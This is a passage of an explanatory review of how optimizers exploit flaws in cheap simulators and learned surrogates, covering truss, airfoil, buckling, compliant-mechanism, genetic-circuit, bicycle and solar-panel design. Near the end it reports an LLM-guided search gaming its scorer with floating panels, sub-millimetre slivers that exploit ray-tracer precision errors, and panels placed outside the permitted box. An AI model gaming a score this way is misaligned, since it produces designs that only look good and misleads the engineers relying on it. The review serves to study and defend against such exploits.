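Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, used a less demanding method. He took the idea from an engineer whose company always tilted the stated loads by up to 30 degrees when it used commercial optimization software. Kočvara's program optimizes the structure, calculates which tilt of each load would make it most compliant, adds the dangerous tilted loads to the original ones and optimizes again. It stops when the worst tilt raises the compliance by no more than 5%.

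In the simplest example, a horizontal force acts on a truss, and the optimizer returns a single horizontal bar, which has no stiffness against a vertical push. The program then adds the same force tilted upward by about 17 degrees, and the optimizer returns a truss that handles this tilt well. A downward tilt still makes it 2.25 times as compliant. The search produces a truss that passes only after the program adds the downward tilt too.

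| Structure | Worst tilt, no correction | After one round | After two rounds | Final price under the original loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truss with one load | unlimited | 2.25 | 1.00 | 38% |
| Truss with three loads | unlimited | 1.55 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Plate with one load | 35.9 | 3.35 | 1.04 | 16% |

(The middle columns give the worst compliance under tilted loads as a multiple of the compliance for which the optimizer designed the structure.)

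A half-finished correction can be worse than a finished one in every respect. After one round of correction, the plate was 60% more compliant than the original under the original load, compared with 16% after two. For the one-load truss, the penalty likewise fell from 46% to 38%. A structure that has to resist an upward tilt but not a downward one can be lopsided, which makes it less suited to a straight pull.

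These increases are much larger than the 0.9% for the six-node truss, partly because the added loads are larger. A sideways force of 30% does nine times as much work on the same structure as one of 10%. But the towers also faced occasional loads of 30%, and some needed almost no extra material. The shape of the original optimum matters more. A single bar has to become a triangle, while a tower that already has bars in nearly the right places only needs some of them thickened.

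### Airfoils at a single flight condition

An airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, has a similar weakness when an optimizer minimizes its drag at one speed and one amount of lift. Near the speed of sound, much of the drag comes from a shock wave above the wing. Small changes to the surface can nearly remove the shock at the chosen speed, but the optimization omits the rest of the flight, and the shock returns when the aircraft flies slightly faster or slower.

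Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, showed that optimizing at a single condition lowers the drag there and tends to raise it at neighbouring conditions. Adding a few more conditions may not solve the problem, because the optimizer can produce a separate dip in drag at each one. Li, Huyse and Padula (2002), in *Robust airfoil optimization to achieve drag reduction over a range of Mach numbers*, proved that avoiding this requires more flight conditions than there are free shape variables. Their example has 20 variables, so it would need at least 21 conditions. To avoid that much computation, they developed a method in which each step of the search aims to reduce drag across the whole range of speeds.

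An airfoil optimized for a range of speeds cannot beat the best airfoil for a single speed at that speed, so some loss at the original condition is unavoidable. But an airliner cruises most of the time within a narrow range of speeds, and its fuel use depends on drag over whole flights rather than at one speed. An airfoil optimized for the range can therefore use less fuel overall.

### Structures that reach several limits at once

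Standard software estimates a column's buckling load by solving an eigenvalue problem for a perfectly straight, perfectly elastic structure. Real structures are slightly crooked, and how much this matters depends on the design.

A thin metal panel with ribs may buckle as a whole, or the sheet between the ribs may wrinkle while the ribs stay straight. If the whole panel would buckle first, an optimizer can move material from the sheet to the ribs, and if the sheet would wrinkle first, it can do the opposite. The computed buckling load is usually highest when both failures occur at the same load.

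That is also where small defects can do the most harm. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala explain in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (2016) that a stiffened plate can remain stable after it first buckles if the two buckling loads are far apart. When the loads are close together, one kind of buckling sets off the other, and the plate can suddenly lose its strength. J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt, who studied elastic instability in the 1970s, called this the danger of naive optimization.

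Warner Koiter's 1945 theory describes how strength falls with the size of the defect. For many structures that become unstable after buckling, the maximum load is

λmax = λperfect (1 − Sθ₀^(2/3))

Here θ₀ is the size of the imperfection, λperfect is the maximum load without it, and S measures the structure's sensitivity to it. Because of the power 2/3, tiny defects reduce the maximum load disproportionately. Making defects eight times smaller still leaves a quarter of the original loss.

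Kouhia and colleagues analyze a simple case where the two failures are buckling and yielding (permanent deformation of the metal) rather than two kinds of buckling. They model a square column as a rigid bar on a springy base. The optimizer chooses the column's width and the strength of its material. It minimizes strength times volume, a rough measure of cost, while checking separately that the column neither yields nor buckles elastically under the design load. In the naive optimum they examine, the yield load and the elastic buckling load both equal the design load.

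The checks omit the interaction between the two failures. Compression uses some of the material's strength, leaving less to resist bending. If λ is the actual load divided by the design load, the base keeps a fraction 1 − λ² of its stiffness in this model. The column therefore buckles when λ = 1 − λ², or λ = 0.618. A design that passes both checks fails at 62% of its design load, even if perfectly straight.

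A slight initial lean lowers the figure further. For a column 20 times as tall as it is wide, their equations give:

| Initial lean | Maximum load as a share of the design load |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 0.1 mm per metre of height | 60% |
| 1 mm per metre | 55% |
| 5 mm per metre | 44% |

In this model, part of the correction adds no cost. A column with twice the cross-section and half the material strength costs the same, and with a lean of 5 mm per metre it carries 71% of the design load instead of 44%. To carry the full load, this thicker column needs material about 53% stronger, which raises the cost by the same percentage. When Kouhia and colleagues add sensitivity to defects as an objective, the search accordingly selects the weakest permitted material and the thickest column.

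But the thicker column also weighs twice as much. The added weight may be acceptable in a building but prohibitive in an aircraft, so how severe the correction is can depend on which measure is used.

In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues crushed five ribbed aluminium panels that they had optimized with linear buckling theory. Two kinds of buckling interacted strongly in every final failure. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues later built an allowance for initial crookedness into the optimization and recalculated the resulting panel with a nonlinear simulation, which can follow a structure beyond the point where it first buckles.

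### Checkerboards

Checkerboards come from numerical error, unlike the failures above. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the computed stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and found that the checkerboard's was artificially high. Before that, researchers had taken checkerboards for an efficient microstructure, according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998).

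The error comes from how simple finite elements represent deformation. The software tracks a four-cornered element's movement only at its corners and keeps its edges straight. Suppose it evenly stretches a large checkerboard of solid and empty squares. At each corner, two solid squares meet diagonally and pull with equal and opposite forces, so every solid square deforms exactly as it would inside a solid block. Since half the squares are solid, the computed stiffness is half that of the block.

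A checkerboard of solid and empty squares appears to have half the stiffness of solid material, the most that any half-solid arrangement can have. That is four times the stiffness of the same amount of material spread evenly, which gets only 12.5% of the solid stiffness under the usual penalty. In reality, the solid squares touch only at their corners. A force passing through a single point causes unlimited stress and deformation there, so an ideal checkerboard has no stiffness.

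The model overrates checkerboards every time they appear, so finding this error doesn't depend on chance, unlike finding the random errors behind the optimizer's curse.

Elements with eight or nine nodes can represent the deformation better, but they take much more computing and do not always prevent checkerboards. In one example from Díaz and Sigmund, these elements prevented them only when the penalty exponent was below 2.29, while the typical value is 3. Some programs smooth the final image, which hides the pattern without correcting the calculation that produced it. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this and warn that many commercial programs do it automatically.

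Filters are the more common remedy. In a version Sigmund introduced in 1994, the software averages the estimated benefit of adding material to an element with the benefits for its eight neighbours. The estimate for an isolated solid element is then no longer much higher than the estimates for the empty elements beside it, and the alternation disappears.

A filter with a fixed physical radius also stops the structure from getting finer and finer as the elements shrink, because it rules out details below a certain size. Without that limit, replacing one thick bar with several thin ones generally improves the score, so the designs never settle on a final answer. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam whose layout becomes much more intricate when the number of elements rises from 600 to 5,400.

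Losing fine detail can make a structure only slightly less stiff. In *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization*, Sigmund optimized a standard test beam with filters of different sizes, requiring it to stay stiff even if manufacturing removed a layer about as thick as the filter radius. On the same grid, quadrupling the filter radius raised the compliance of the beam as designed from 190.7 to 196.2, or 2.9%.

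### Hinges made of a single point

The same flaw is harder to remove from compliant mechanisms, which are single pieces of material that produce motion by bending. They are useful at microscopic scale, where reliable joints are hard to make from separate parts. A common test problem is the force inverter, in which a push at one end should move the other end in the opposite direction. The optimizer maximizes that movement.

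The optimizer tends to return rigid bars that meet at single corner points. In the model, such a point transmits a push or a pull as if it were solid, yet lets the bars rotate almost freely. A real connection thick enough to carry the force also resists rotation, which *SoRoTop* (2024), a program for designing soft robots, takes into account. *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization* (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2004) attributes these hinges to the finite element method and to the way engineers state the problem. A free hinge is a very good way to get a large movement, and the objective does not require the part to bend instead.

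Sigmund found that filters which remove checkerboards only partly prevent these hinges. He optimized an inverter with three kinds of filter and got output movements of 2.13, 2.25 and 2.55. All three designs had localized hinges, and the design with the sharpest hinges had the largest output movement. All three designs would fall apart if manufacturing removed slightly too much material.

He corrected this by optimizing for such errors directly. For each candidate, the software also computed an eroded version, with a layer removed from every edge, and a dilated version, with a layer added. It scored the candidate by the worst of the three. A one-point hinge disappears when the edges erode, which disconnects the mechanism and ruins the score.

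The optimizer then exploited the correction's volume limit, which applied only to the intended design. It filled parts of that design with a faint grey checkerboard, which vanished in the eroded version and became solid in the dilated one, where it added stiffness. The dilated mechanism filled 52% of the available space, although the limit for the intended design was 30%. Even with the grey regions, the intended design performed well enough not to lower the score, which counted only the worst of the three versions.

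Sigmund removed this exploit by dropping the dilated version from the search and scoring each design by the worse of the other two. The resulting inverters had no one-point hinges. With the same filter radius as before, the output movement was 1.69, which is 25% less than the 2.25 of the hinged design from the most common filter. With half that radius, which gives less protection against manufacturing errors, it was 2.12, or 6% less. Compared with the 2.55 of the sharpest-hinged design, the reductions are 34% and 17%.

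A small gripper shows how much such figures depend on which versions the engineer compares. The corrected search gave an output of 0.81, against 0.97 for the hinged design. Sigmund then chose a shape halfway between the eroded and original versions as the manufacturing drawing. Made exactly as drawn, the gripper would have an output of 0.94, 3% less than the hinged design. Its output would be 0.75 with slightly too much material and 0.86 with slightly too little.

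Rahmatalla and Swan removed hinges differently, by attaching stiff imaginary springs to the input and output during the search so that the mechanism had to work against strong resistance. As they made the springs stiffer, the material became more continuous until the hinges disappeared. They then removed the springs and adjusted the amount of material until the mechanism was flexible enough for its real task.

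Limits on the sizes of solid parts and gaps can also prevent small hinges, but the exact rule affects how much performance is lost. In *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (2020), changing the size rule for a force inverter reduced the number of closed cavities and cut the output movement by about 15%. There is still no standard remedy, and *Thermodynamic Topology Optimization of compliant mechanisms including a multi-objective approach* proposes another way to prevent one-point connections.

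### Effects missing from both models

Recalculating a design can reveal an error only where the second model differs from the one used to optimize it. If both models omit the same effect, they will agree about a bad design, so their agreement is not evidence that the design will work.

For the corrected structures above, Kočvara tilts loads only where the engineer has already placed them, partly to avoid applying forces to joints that the best structure would not contain. But Yonekura and Kanno had pointed out that if a search includes uncertain loads at only some of the joints, the resulting structure is generally unstable, because it may have other joints that nothing braces. A structure could therefore pass Kočvara's test and still give way under a small push elsewhere.

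Sigmund's corrected inverter performs equally well whether it is made as intended or with its edges eroded, but he had removed the dilated version from the search. When he computed that version afterwards, the output of the inverter with the larger filter radius fell from 1.69 to 0.73. He could find this weakness and reduce it by choosing the halfway drawing because he already knew that manufacturers sometimes leave too much material.

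In the six-node truss, the correction for occasional loads may create a new problem. The compliance formula omits buckling, so it treats a thin bar as equally reliable in compression and in tension. Two of the added diagonals each contain 1.27% of the material, compared with 24.48% for each of the thickest bars, and are 41% longer. If all the bars have the same cross-sectional shape, each of these diagonals buckles at about 1/1,500 of the force needed to buckle one of the thickest bars, but the occasional loads are still a tenth as large as the stated load. Whether a diagonal would buckle depends on the truss's size and material, which the model does not specify.

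## Experiments with cheap and learned simulators

Engineers can rarely evaluate every truss or airfoil they could have built. But in a small enough design space, a researcher can score every design with both a fast simulator and a more detailed one, and measure exactly what is lost by relying on the fast one.

### Genetic circuits scored twice

A genetic circuit is a set of genes that makes a cell carry out a logical function, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are present. Each gene acts as a logic gate, and biologists have published libraries of gates with measured properties. Once the layout of a circuit is fixed, designing it means choosing which gates to use. In *Fidelity Regret*, Noah Flynn enumerated 21,362 designs of three or four gates, with gates from five libraries for yeast and two species of bacteria.

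The cheap simulator predicts a circuit's average output and scores the circuit by the ratio of its weakest "on" signal to its strongest "off" signal. Flynn compared this score with four reference scores. Two include variation between cells, one measures how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and one measures how fast the circuit responds.

Fidelity regret is the reference score that an engineer gives up by building the cheap simulator's favourite:

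Reg = max s_ref(d) − s_ref(d_cheap)

Here s_ref(d) is the reference score of design d, the maximum is over all designs, and d_cheap is the design with the highest cheap score. Flynn divides the regret by the range of reference scores, so 0 means d_cheap is the best design and 1 means it is the worst. If reference scores run from 2 to 10 and d_cheap has a reference score of 7, the regret is 3 and the normalized regret is 3/8, or 0.375.

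The actual mean normalized regret was close to that, at 0.369 over 72 combinations of library, layout and reference. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only 6. Random choice would have an expected regret of about 0.54, so choosing with the cheap simulator achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance.

The loss depended heavily on the reference. The cheap simulator's top-ranked design typically ranked above 93% or 94% of all designs on the two measures that include cell-to-cell variation, but above only 55% on growth, which is hardly better than a random pick. In the yeast library, the mean regret was 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth.

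Of these two references, signal quality is a more detailed version of what the cheap simulator already tries to predict, while the burden on growth is an effect it omits. In four of the five libraries, gates that did well in the cheap simulator had a very slight tendency to be worse for growth. So in these circuits, leaving out a requirement usually did more harm than modeling the included one crudely.

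The size of the regret in any one combination is less certain than its existence. Flynn's main count ignores the order of the gates, which affects performance. In the worst case, a yeast circuit scored for growth, regret fell from 0.999 to 0.123 when he included every ordering. Across the eight combinations he checked this way, regret rose in three and fell in five but always stayed above zero. Normalizing can also make a small loss look large. One bacterial circuit had a regret of 0.870 for response time but responded only about 22% slower than the best available.

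The reference is itself a prediction for the whole circuit, calculated by combining laboratory measurements of single gates. Nobody built the circuits to test that step. Errors in the measurements also carry over into the prediction. One library's published table has a misplaced decimal point, and correcting it lowered the unnormalized regret for signal quality from 1.18 to 0.88.

### What more searching does

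Flynn also had language models propose circuits and measured how regret changed with longer searches. When the models revised each proposal using its score from the cheap simulator, average regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. When they made more proposals and the cheap simulator picked the best, regret fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed near 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two Anthropic models.

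Regret could rise because of long searches in general rather than because of what the simplified simulator omits. To test this, Flynn scored the same proposals for one yeast circuit, selected in the same way, against two references, one for growth and one for how well the circuit separates "on" from "off" signals. The simplified simulator's top-ranked design has a regret of 0.771 for growth but is the best possible design for signal separation. As the search intensified, regret for growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret for signal separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

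More search thus brought the designs closer to the one that the cheap simulator scored highest, which helped or hurt depending on what the engineer needed. In the simple theory, where errors are independent and normally distributed, a wider search never does harm. Growth burden breaks the independence assumption when the gates that raise the cheap simulator's score also slow the cell's growth.

A better optimizer should then produce worse designs when the score omits something important. Opus found the design that the cheap simulator scored highest in 86% of runs, and Haiku did in 60%. Across 44 matched combinations, Opus's designs had higher cheap scores than Haiku's but also 0.053 more regret on average (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105). This evidence is weak because the interval barely excludes zero and the comparison covers only two models. Flynn excluded a third, Claude Sonnet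 4.5, because most of its answers hit the length limit before finishing.

Conventional optimizers also reached bad designs. In 16 settings scored for growth, their regret ranged from 0.79 to 3.25 times that of the design the cheap simulator ranked highest.

### How a search finds a surrogate's errors

The low-compute simulator of genetic circuits is inaccurate mainly because it omits an effect. A search that uses a learned surrogate can also exploit the surrogate's approximation errors.

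In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), a learned generator proposes laser pulses intended to produce a chosen outcome, and a surrogate predicts how far each pulse will miss it. The paper shows that the predicted miss differs from the true miss by at most the surrogate's error for that pulse. A bad pulse can therefore look good only where the surrogate is inaccurate, and training the generator to minimize the predicted miss can lead it to such pulses.

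The "optimization illusion" that Song and colleagues describe in chip inductors is an exploit of this kind. Their method searches over compressed descriptions of a coil's electrical behaviour, which a network expands into full curves. If the search reaches descriptions unlike those in the training data, the network can still produce smooth, plausible curves that no physical coil could have. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of the coil's quality factor, a measure of how little energy it wastes, have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough for the coil to miss its target.

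Song and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing the training data differently. Most randomly drawn coils behave in common ways, and very few show extreme behaviour. Half of the training set therefore comes from a search for coils whose predicted behaviour is far from that of any coil already simulated. They also run a full electromagnetic simulation of the final layout and, if the layout fails, restart or refine the search that produced it.

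Optimizers of power modules, which package high-current electronic switches, also found errors at the edges of the data. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), the surrogate's largest errors in ceramic stress occurred in the designs selected for low ceramic stress. Its predictions for these designs were too low by about a quarter. The researchers simulated the selected designs, added the results to the training data and searched again. Two rounds removed most of the error for designs that balanced several goals, but no design then had lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the database. The researchers suspect that the surrogate was still limiting the search for low-stress designs, so a better module may exist.

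*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested eight optimizers on aerodynamic problems, and its airfoil surrogate had a larger error on the winning design than on average. The surrogate's average drag error is 0.37% in smooth flow and 2.0% after the wing stalls, relative to XFOIL, an established airfoil program. For the best airfoil found in a search for the highest lift-to-drag ratio, the surrogate and XFOIL disagreed about that ratio by roughly 9%, and for some other airfoils by up to 18%. The error is larger partly because the ratio divides one predicted quantity by another, and partly because the optimizer searched where the surrogate is least reliable.

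When the optimizers instead minimized drag over several flight conditions, the disagreement was at most 2.67% for the best designs. Averaging over conditions may make errors harder to exploit, since they must favour an airfoil at several conditions at once. But drag is also easier to predict than the ratio, which may explain some of the difference.

In the same benchmark, every optimizer found a car with very low predicted drag and a visibly drooping rear. Fazliani and colleagues could not measure how much of the improvement was false because the original simulations had used restricted commercial software, leaving them only the surrogate to evaluate new shapes. They recommend requiring a minimum ground clearance at the rear, which the drag score did not include.

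A surrogate can also mispredict a whole set of trade-offs. Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, trained surrogates for a voltage converter and searched for designs that balanced voltage gain against output ripple. When they recalculated the selected designs with a circuit simulator, the results differed sharply from the predictions in all ten runs. They attribute this mainly to the ripple, whose rare extreme values the surrogates learned poorly. Such outputs are a likely source of the heavy-tailed errors that, in theory, make selection most dangerous.

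### Conservative scores

One possible defence is to make a surrogate score unfamiliar designs conservatively. Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021, do this during training by finding designs that an optimizer would move towards as it leaves the data, and lowering the surrogate's scores for them. The search is then less likely to leave the region that the training data covers.

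Flynn tested a related idea rather than these models. He made eight versions of the cheap simulator with slightly different parameters and gave each circuit roughly the worst of its eight scores, so a circuit scored lower when the versions disagreed about it.

He compared this with other ways of scoring designs, giving each search the same computing budget of two modeled seconds. The table shows how much of the cheap simulator's regret each search recovered. A value of 1 means the search found the best design in the reference, 0 means it did no better than the design the cheap simulator scored highest, and a negative value means it did worse.

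| Score that guides the search | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.01 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.16 |
| Worst of eight versions | 0.15 | −3.50 | −1.98 | 0.06 |
| Cheap simulator plus learned correction | 0.77 | too expensive | −0.48 | too expensive |
| Reference simulator | 0.94 | −2.17 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Pessimism made the result worse in three of the four cases. The small gain for growth in yeast came almost entirely from combining eight versions, not from pessimism. In a wider test of 608 selections with various pessimistic scores, regret fell in 61, rose in 137 and did not change in 410.

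The approach depends on the versions' predictions differing most for the designs that the cheap simulator overrates, but the typical correlation between disagreement and the loss in the reference was only 0.09. All eight versions had the same equations and therefore the same omissions, so their predictions could agree closely even for a circuit that slows growth.

Flynn's results don't rule out conservative objective models for learned surrogates whose errors grow outside the training data, as in the chip inductors. For those surrogates, a design's distance from the data gives some indication of the error, but it is much less useful for detecting an omitted effect, which may be just as harmful in a familiar design as in an unusual one.

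### Re-scoring the best candidates

A more direct remedy is to shortlist designs with the cheap simulator and choose among them with the reference. Flynn's rule uses 34% of the computing budget to evaluate the cheap simulator's top designs with the reference, then selects the best.

He tested the rule in 360 combinations of library, layout, reference and budget. For these tests he measured excess regret, the loss beyond the smallest loss achievable in each combination, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier average of 0.369.

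| Reference | Mean excess regret, cheap simulator only | Mean excess regret, with re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Signal separation | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Growth | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response time | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| All | 0.305 | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat the cheap simulator alone in 330 of the 360 combinations. Its advantage over the reference alone was less consistent. The reference alone had a mean excess regret of 0.034, but re-scoring beat it in 161 combinations, tied in 37 and lost in 162.

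Flynn chose 34% using the same data he used to evaluate the rule, without holding back a library for a final test. The exact percentage may therefore not suit other problems, and the improvement may be smaller on them. But the drop from 0.305 to 0.016 is so large that tuning a single number is unlikely to explain most of it.

The better simulator is not always the better guide when the time budget is small. One reference evaluation of signal quality takes as long as 67 runs of the cheap simulator, so the optimizers got only about 32 evaluations in two seconds. In yeast, that was too few to improve on their starting designs, which is why the reference did worse than the cheap simulator in the earlier table. A reference evaluation of growth takes only about twice as long as the cheap score, and for growth the reference was the best guide in both libraries.

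The engineer also has to know which effect to check. A variant of Flynn's rule first measures how well the faster simulator agrees with the reference, then decides how to spend the rest of the budget. When he measured agreement on signal quality but needed a circuit that was good for growth, normalized regret rose by up to 0.355.

Flynn found that estimating regret from only the cheap simulator's shortlist gives too low a figure, because better circuits may lie further down the ranking. Estimates from a random sample of all the designs improved as the sample grew. It therefore makes sense to use the shortlist to choose a design and a separate random sample to estimate regret.

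For growth in yeast, adding a correction learned from a few reference evaluations to the approximate score recovered 77% of the regret. For signal quality, Flynn found that such a correction could be accurate on random designs but poor on those an optimizer selected. In yeast, the corrected score's error on high-scoring designs was 34% larger than the uncorrected score's. A search can exploit the correction because it is also a surrogate.

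Other researchers retrain the surrogate on the designs it selects. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) starts with a surrogate trained on random detector layouts and uses it to produce hundreds of thousands of new ones. A physical simulator checks these, and the checked designs are added to the training data for the next round. The advantage over searching directly with the simulator was greatest for the largest detectors. Much as in the two rounds of retraining for power modules, the surrogate gets new data on the designs the optimizer reaches, which is where it makes errors.

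Another possible correction is to ban bad components. Flynn used the reference scores to calculate the best result that any list of permitted gates could achieve while leaving at least a quarter of the designs available. Banning gates this way reduced average regret from 0.344 to 0.058, but some regret remained in 30 of 52 combinations. An engineer without the reference scores would do worse.

### Bicycle frames

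Learned generators had already shown a similar split between performance and validity. In *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), Lyle Regenwetter, Faez Ahmed and colleagues trained three generative models on about 4,000 valid bicycle frames. Each frame had 37 design variables and ten measures of structural performance, including weight and how far it bent under load.

The first model only imitated the data. Its frames were realistic, but according to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, none was significantly better than the existing ones and some were heavier or weaker. The second model's training objective also rewarded performance and variety. This model produced some frames lighter and stronger than those in the data, and others whose tubes overlapped or did not fit together.

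For the third model, the team added performance targets and a classifier to detect invalid frames, trained with the help of about 300 examples. This model satisfied the geometric constraints much more often and had the best overall performance scores. The correction apparently did not reduce performance, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the third model also had more specific performance goals. Its average success rate on those goals was barely higher than the second model's.

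The paper's other case study tested diffusion models that generate load-bearing structures directly. A model that received a calculated map of the stresses produced structures whose median compliance was within 2.0% of a conventional optimizer's, but 6.6% contained disconnected material. With a quick estimate of the stresses instead, the compliance error rose to 9.6% and the share with disconnected material to 9.0%.

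### Later benchmarks of generative models

Two years later, *BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, scoring whole bicycles on ten objectives and 40 constraints that covered strength, air resistance, fit and appearance. The best generator combined a diffusion model with optimization and broke no constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke an average of 0.45 constraints per bicycle, or 1.29 when it had to design for a particular rider and purpose. The comparison favoured the other methods, which could use up to a million evaluations, whereas GPT-5 saw 50 example designs and their scores. The comparison is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

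The apparent gain depends strongly on the baseline. The benchmark's quality score measures how good and varied a set of valid designs is. The best generator scored 5.6 times as high as the full set of human-made designs, but only 29% higher than a selection of valid ones. Most of the human designs failed a strength requirement, largely because people using the drawing software had rarely adjusted the thickness of the tubes, which is hard to see on the screen.

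Several of the benchmark's evaluators, including those for strength and air resistance, are learned surrogates. The generators could optimize against the same evaluators that later graded them, so some of the 29% may be exploits. Checking this would require a separate physical simulation of the winning bicycles.

In tests by Felten and colleagues, generators without an optimizer did much worse at meeting constraints. A diffusion model exceeded the material limit in almost every beam and heat conductor it designed, and the best of the three generators exceeded it in 68% of beams and 75% of heat conductors. These rates count any excess, however slight, and an optimizer can often use such a design as a starting point. For airfoils, the representation made a large difference. About 30% of the shapes from a standard generator made the flow simulation fail, compared with 1.4% from a generator restricted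 to smooth curves.

Repairing invalid designs can work well, at least when judged by the measure used for the repair. *MiDShip* (2026), a benchmark for ship cargo holds, includes 3,127 designs that broke an average of 10.3 requirements each. Of the 6,237 repaired versions that the researchers kept, 79% broke none. The share among all attempted repairs could be lower.

*Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026) reports improved designs for the movable panels of a car body, based on direct structural simulation rather than the surrogate alone. The lightest generated design weighed 10.3% less than the baseline, and the stiffest moved 37.3% less under load. Some other candidates exceeded the allowable stress, even though the generators were trained only on designs that had passed the automated checks.

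## AI agents that design through simulators

In Flynn's tests, language models chose genetic parts for a fixed layout. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs and read their output, has more freedom. It can write a design, simulate it, study the results and revise it, often for hours without help. Three groups tested such agents on hardware design in 2026. One group checked the winning designs for impossible features, another built them, and the third recalculated a design with a fuller physics model.

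### Floating panels and invisible slivers

A solar panel lying flat collects little when the sun is low. In Boston at 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year, it captures about a third of the sunlight that a panel facing the sun would. Bernardi and colleagues showed in 2012 that structures with panels at several angles can collect several times as much energy from the same area of roof. One of these, the "open cube", is a box without a lid that has panels on its floor and four walls.

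In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model search for better photovoltaic structures. The model wrote a short program that outputs a list of triangular panels, then proposed changes to the program to improve its score, which was the energy the structure would collect in Boston on 21 June 2011. A tree search kept the earlier versions and branched out from the promising ones.

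The simulator calculates this energy by ray tracing. It divides each panel into small cells and, for every six minutes of daylight, draws a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. If not, the simulator calculates how much light the cell absorbs at that angle and follows the reflected light to the next panel it reaches.

The first search returned designs about four times as productive as a flat panel. Some of the designs had panels floating in mid-air. Sunlight could pass under these panels to the ones below, whereas a supporting wall would have cast a shadow. The simulator did not model gravity, so floating carried no penalty.

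Brenner and colleagues corrected this with a connectivity check. A program marks every panel that stands on the ground, then repeatedly marks any panel that shares a corner with a marked one until there are none left to add. If a structure has 20 panels and the program marks only 14, the other six are floating, and the structure receives a heavy penalty. The check establishes that panels touch, but not that the structure would stand. As described, it would pass a panel attached at a single corner, which is no stronger than the corner connections in a checkerboard.

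The next search exploited a numerical error by producing slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. The ray tracer compares numbers of limited precision to decide whether a ray hits a panel, and it missed collisions when the gaps were this small. Light passed through solid panels, so several panels in a stack could collect the same sunlight. The fix was to penalize overlapping panels. This rules out the shapes that triggered the error but leaves the ray tracer unchanged, so other shapes might still trigger it.

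The agent also tried placing panels outside the permitted box, where nothing shaded them. The scoring program now gives zero to any structure with panels outside the box.

It is unclear how much panel area the first searches could use. The description of the model sets a limit of 800 square metres, twice the area of the base, while the later searches allowed three, five or 20 times the base. Brenner and colleagues do not state which limit applied when the exploits appeared. The lower one fits poorly with a fourfold score. They cite a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 times for panels that turn to follow the sun, so even twice the area of such panels would collect only about 3.6 times as much as one flat panel, apart from any recaptured reflections. Either the first limit was looser or the score contained further errors. The fourfold figure is therefore not comparable with the later results:

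| Structure | Panel area, relative to base | Daily energy (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| Best design, first limit | up to 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| Best design, second limit | up to 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| Best design, third limit | up to 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

(By the model's own formulas, these energies correspond to a base about 3.5 centimetres wide rather than a roof, so only the ratios are informative.)

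The best design is a box open to the south with a dividing wall inside. It collects 2.9% more energy than the open cube with the same panel area. It collects 2.3 times as much as the flat panel from the same base but needs five times the panel area, so each panel yields less than half of what it would lying flat. The structure makes sense only where space is scarcer than panels.

The last search, with a 20-fold area limit, ended with slightly less energy than the 2330.5 mWh reached under the fivefold limit. The 20-fold limit permits every structure that the fivefold limit does, so its best design must collect at least 2330.5 mWh, and the search failed to find it. Brenner and colleagues see a hint of a physical ceiling, because densely packed walls shade one another, but such a ceiling would not explain the decrease.

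The 2.9% advantage is small compared with what the model omits. The score covers a single day and counts only direct sunlight. The design from the last search has partitions that lean south by 19°, which is the sun's angle from vertical in Boston at noon that day. In late December the angle is about 66°. Nobody has recalculated the winning designs' scores over a whole year.

The method of finding exploits could also miss small errors. A second AI agent and a human expert checked the winning designs for violations of physics. Floating panels and a fourfold gain are easy to notice, but an error that adds only 2 or 3% might not be. The same agent had already found several small mistakes in the original simulation code, including one in the calculation of refraction after a reflection.

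### Robots that crossed only in simulation

A physical test can expose an error that nobody suspected. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design small robots that cross obstacles. The ten obstacles included a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, and each had three levels of difficulty. The agents had a stock of about 3,000 plastic bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors, and could add a 3D-printed part of their own design if they failed without one. The robots had no sensors, so each agent also wrote a fixed sequence of motor commands.

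A robot passed in simulation if it reached the goal in time and stayed upright there for five seconds. It had to do this in three runs: one from the normal start, one with the start shifted by a millimetre, and one with the commands delayed by 50 milliseconds.

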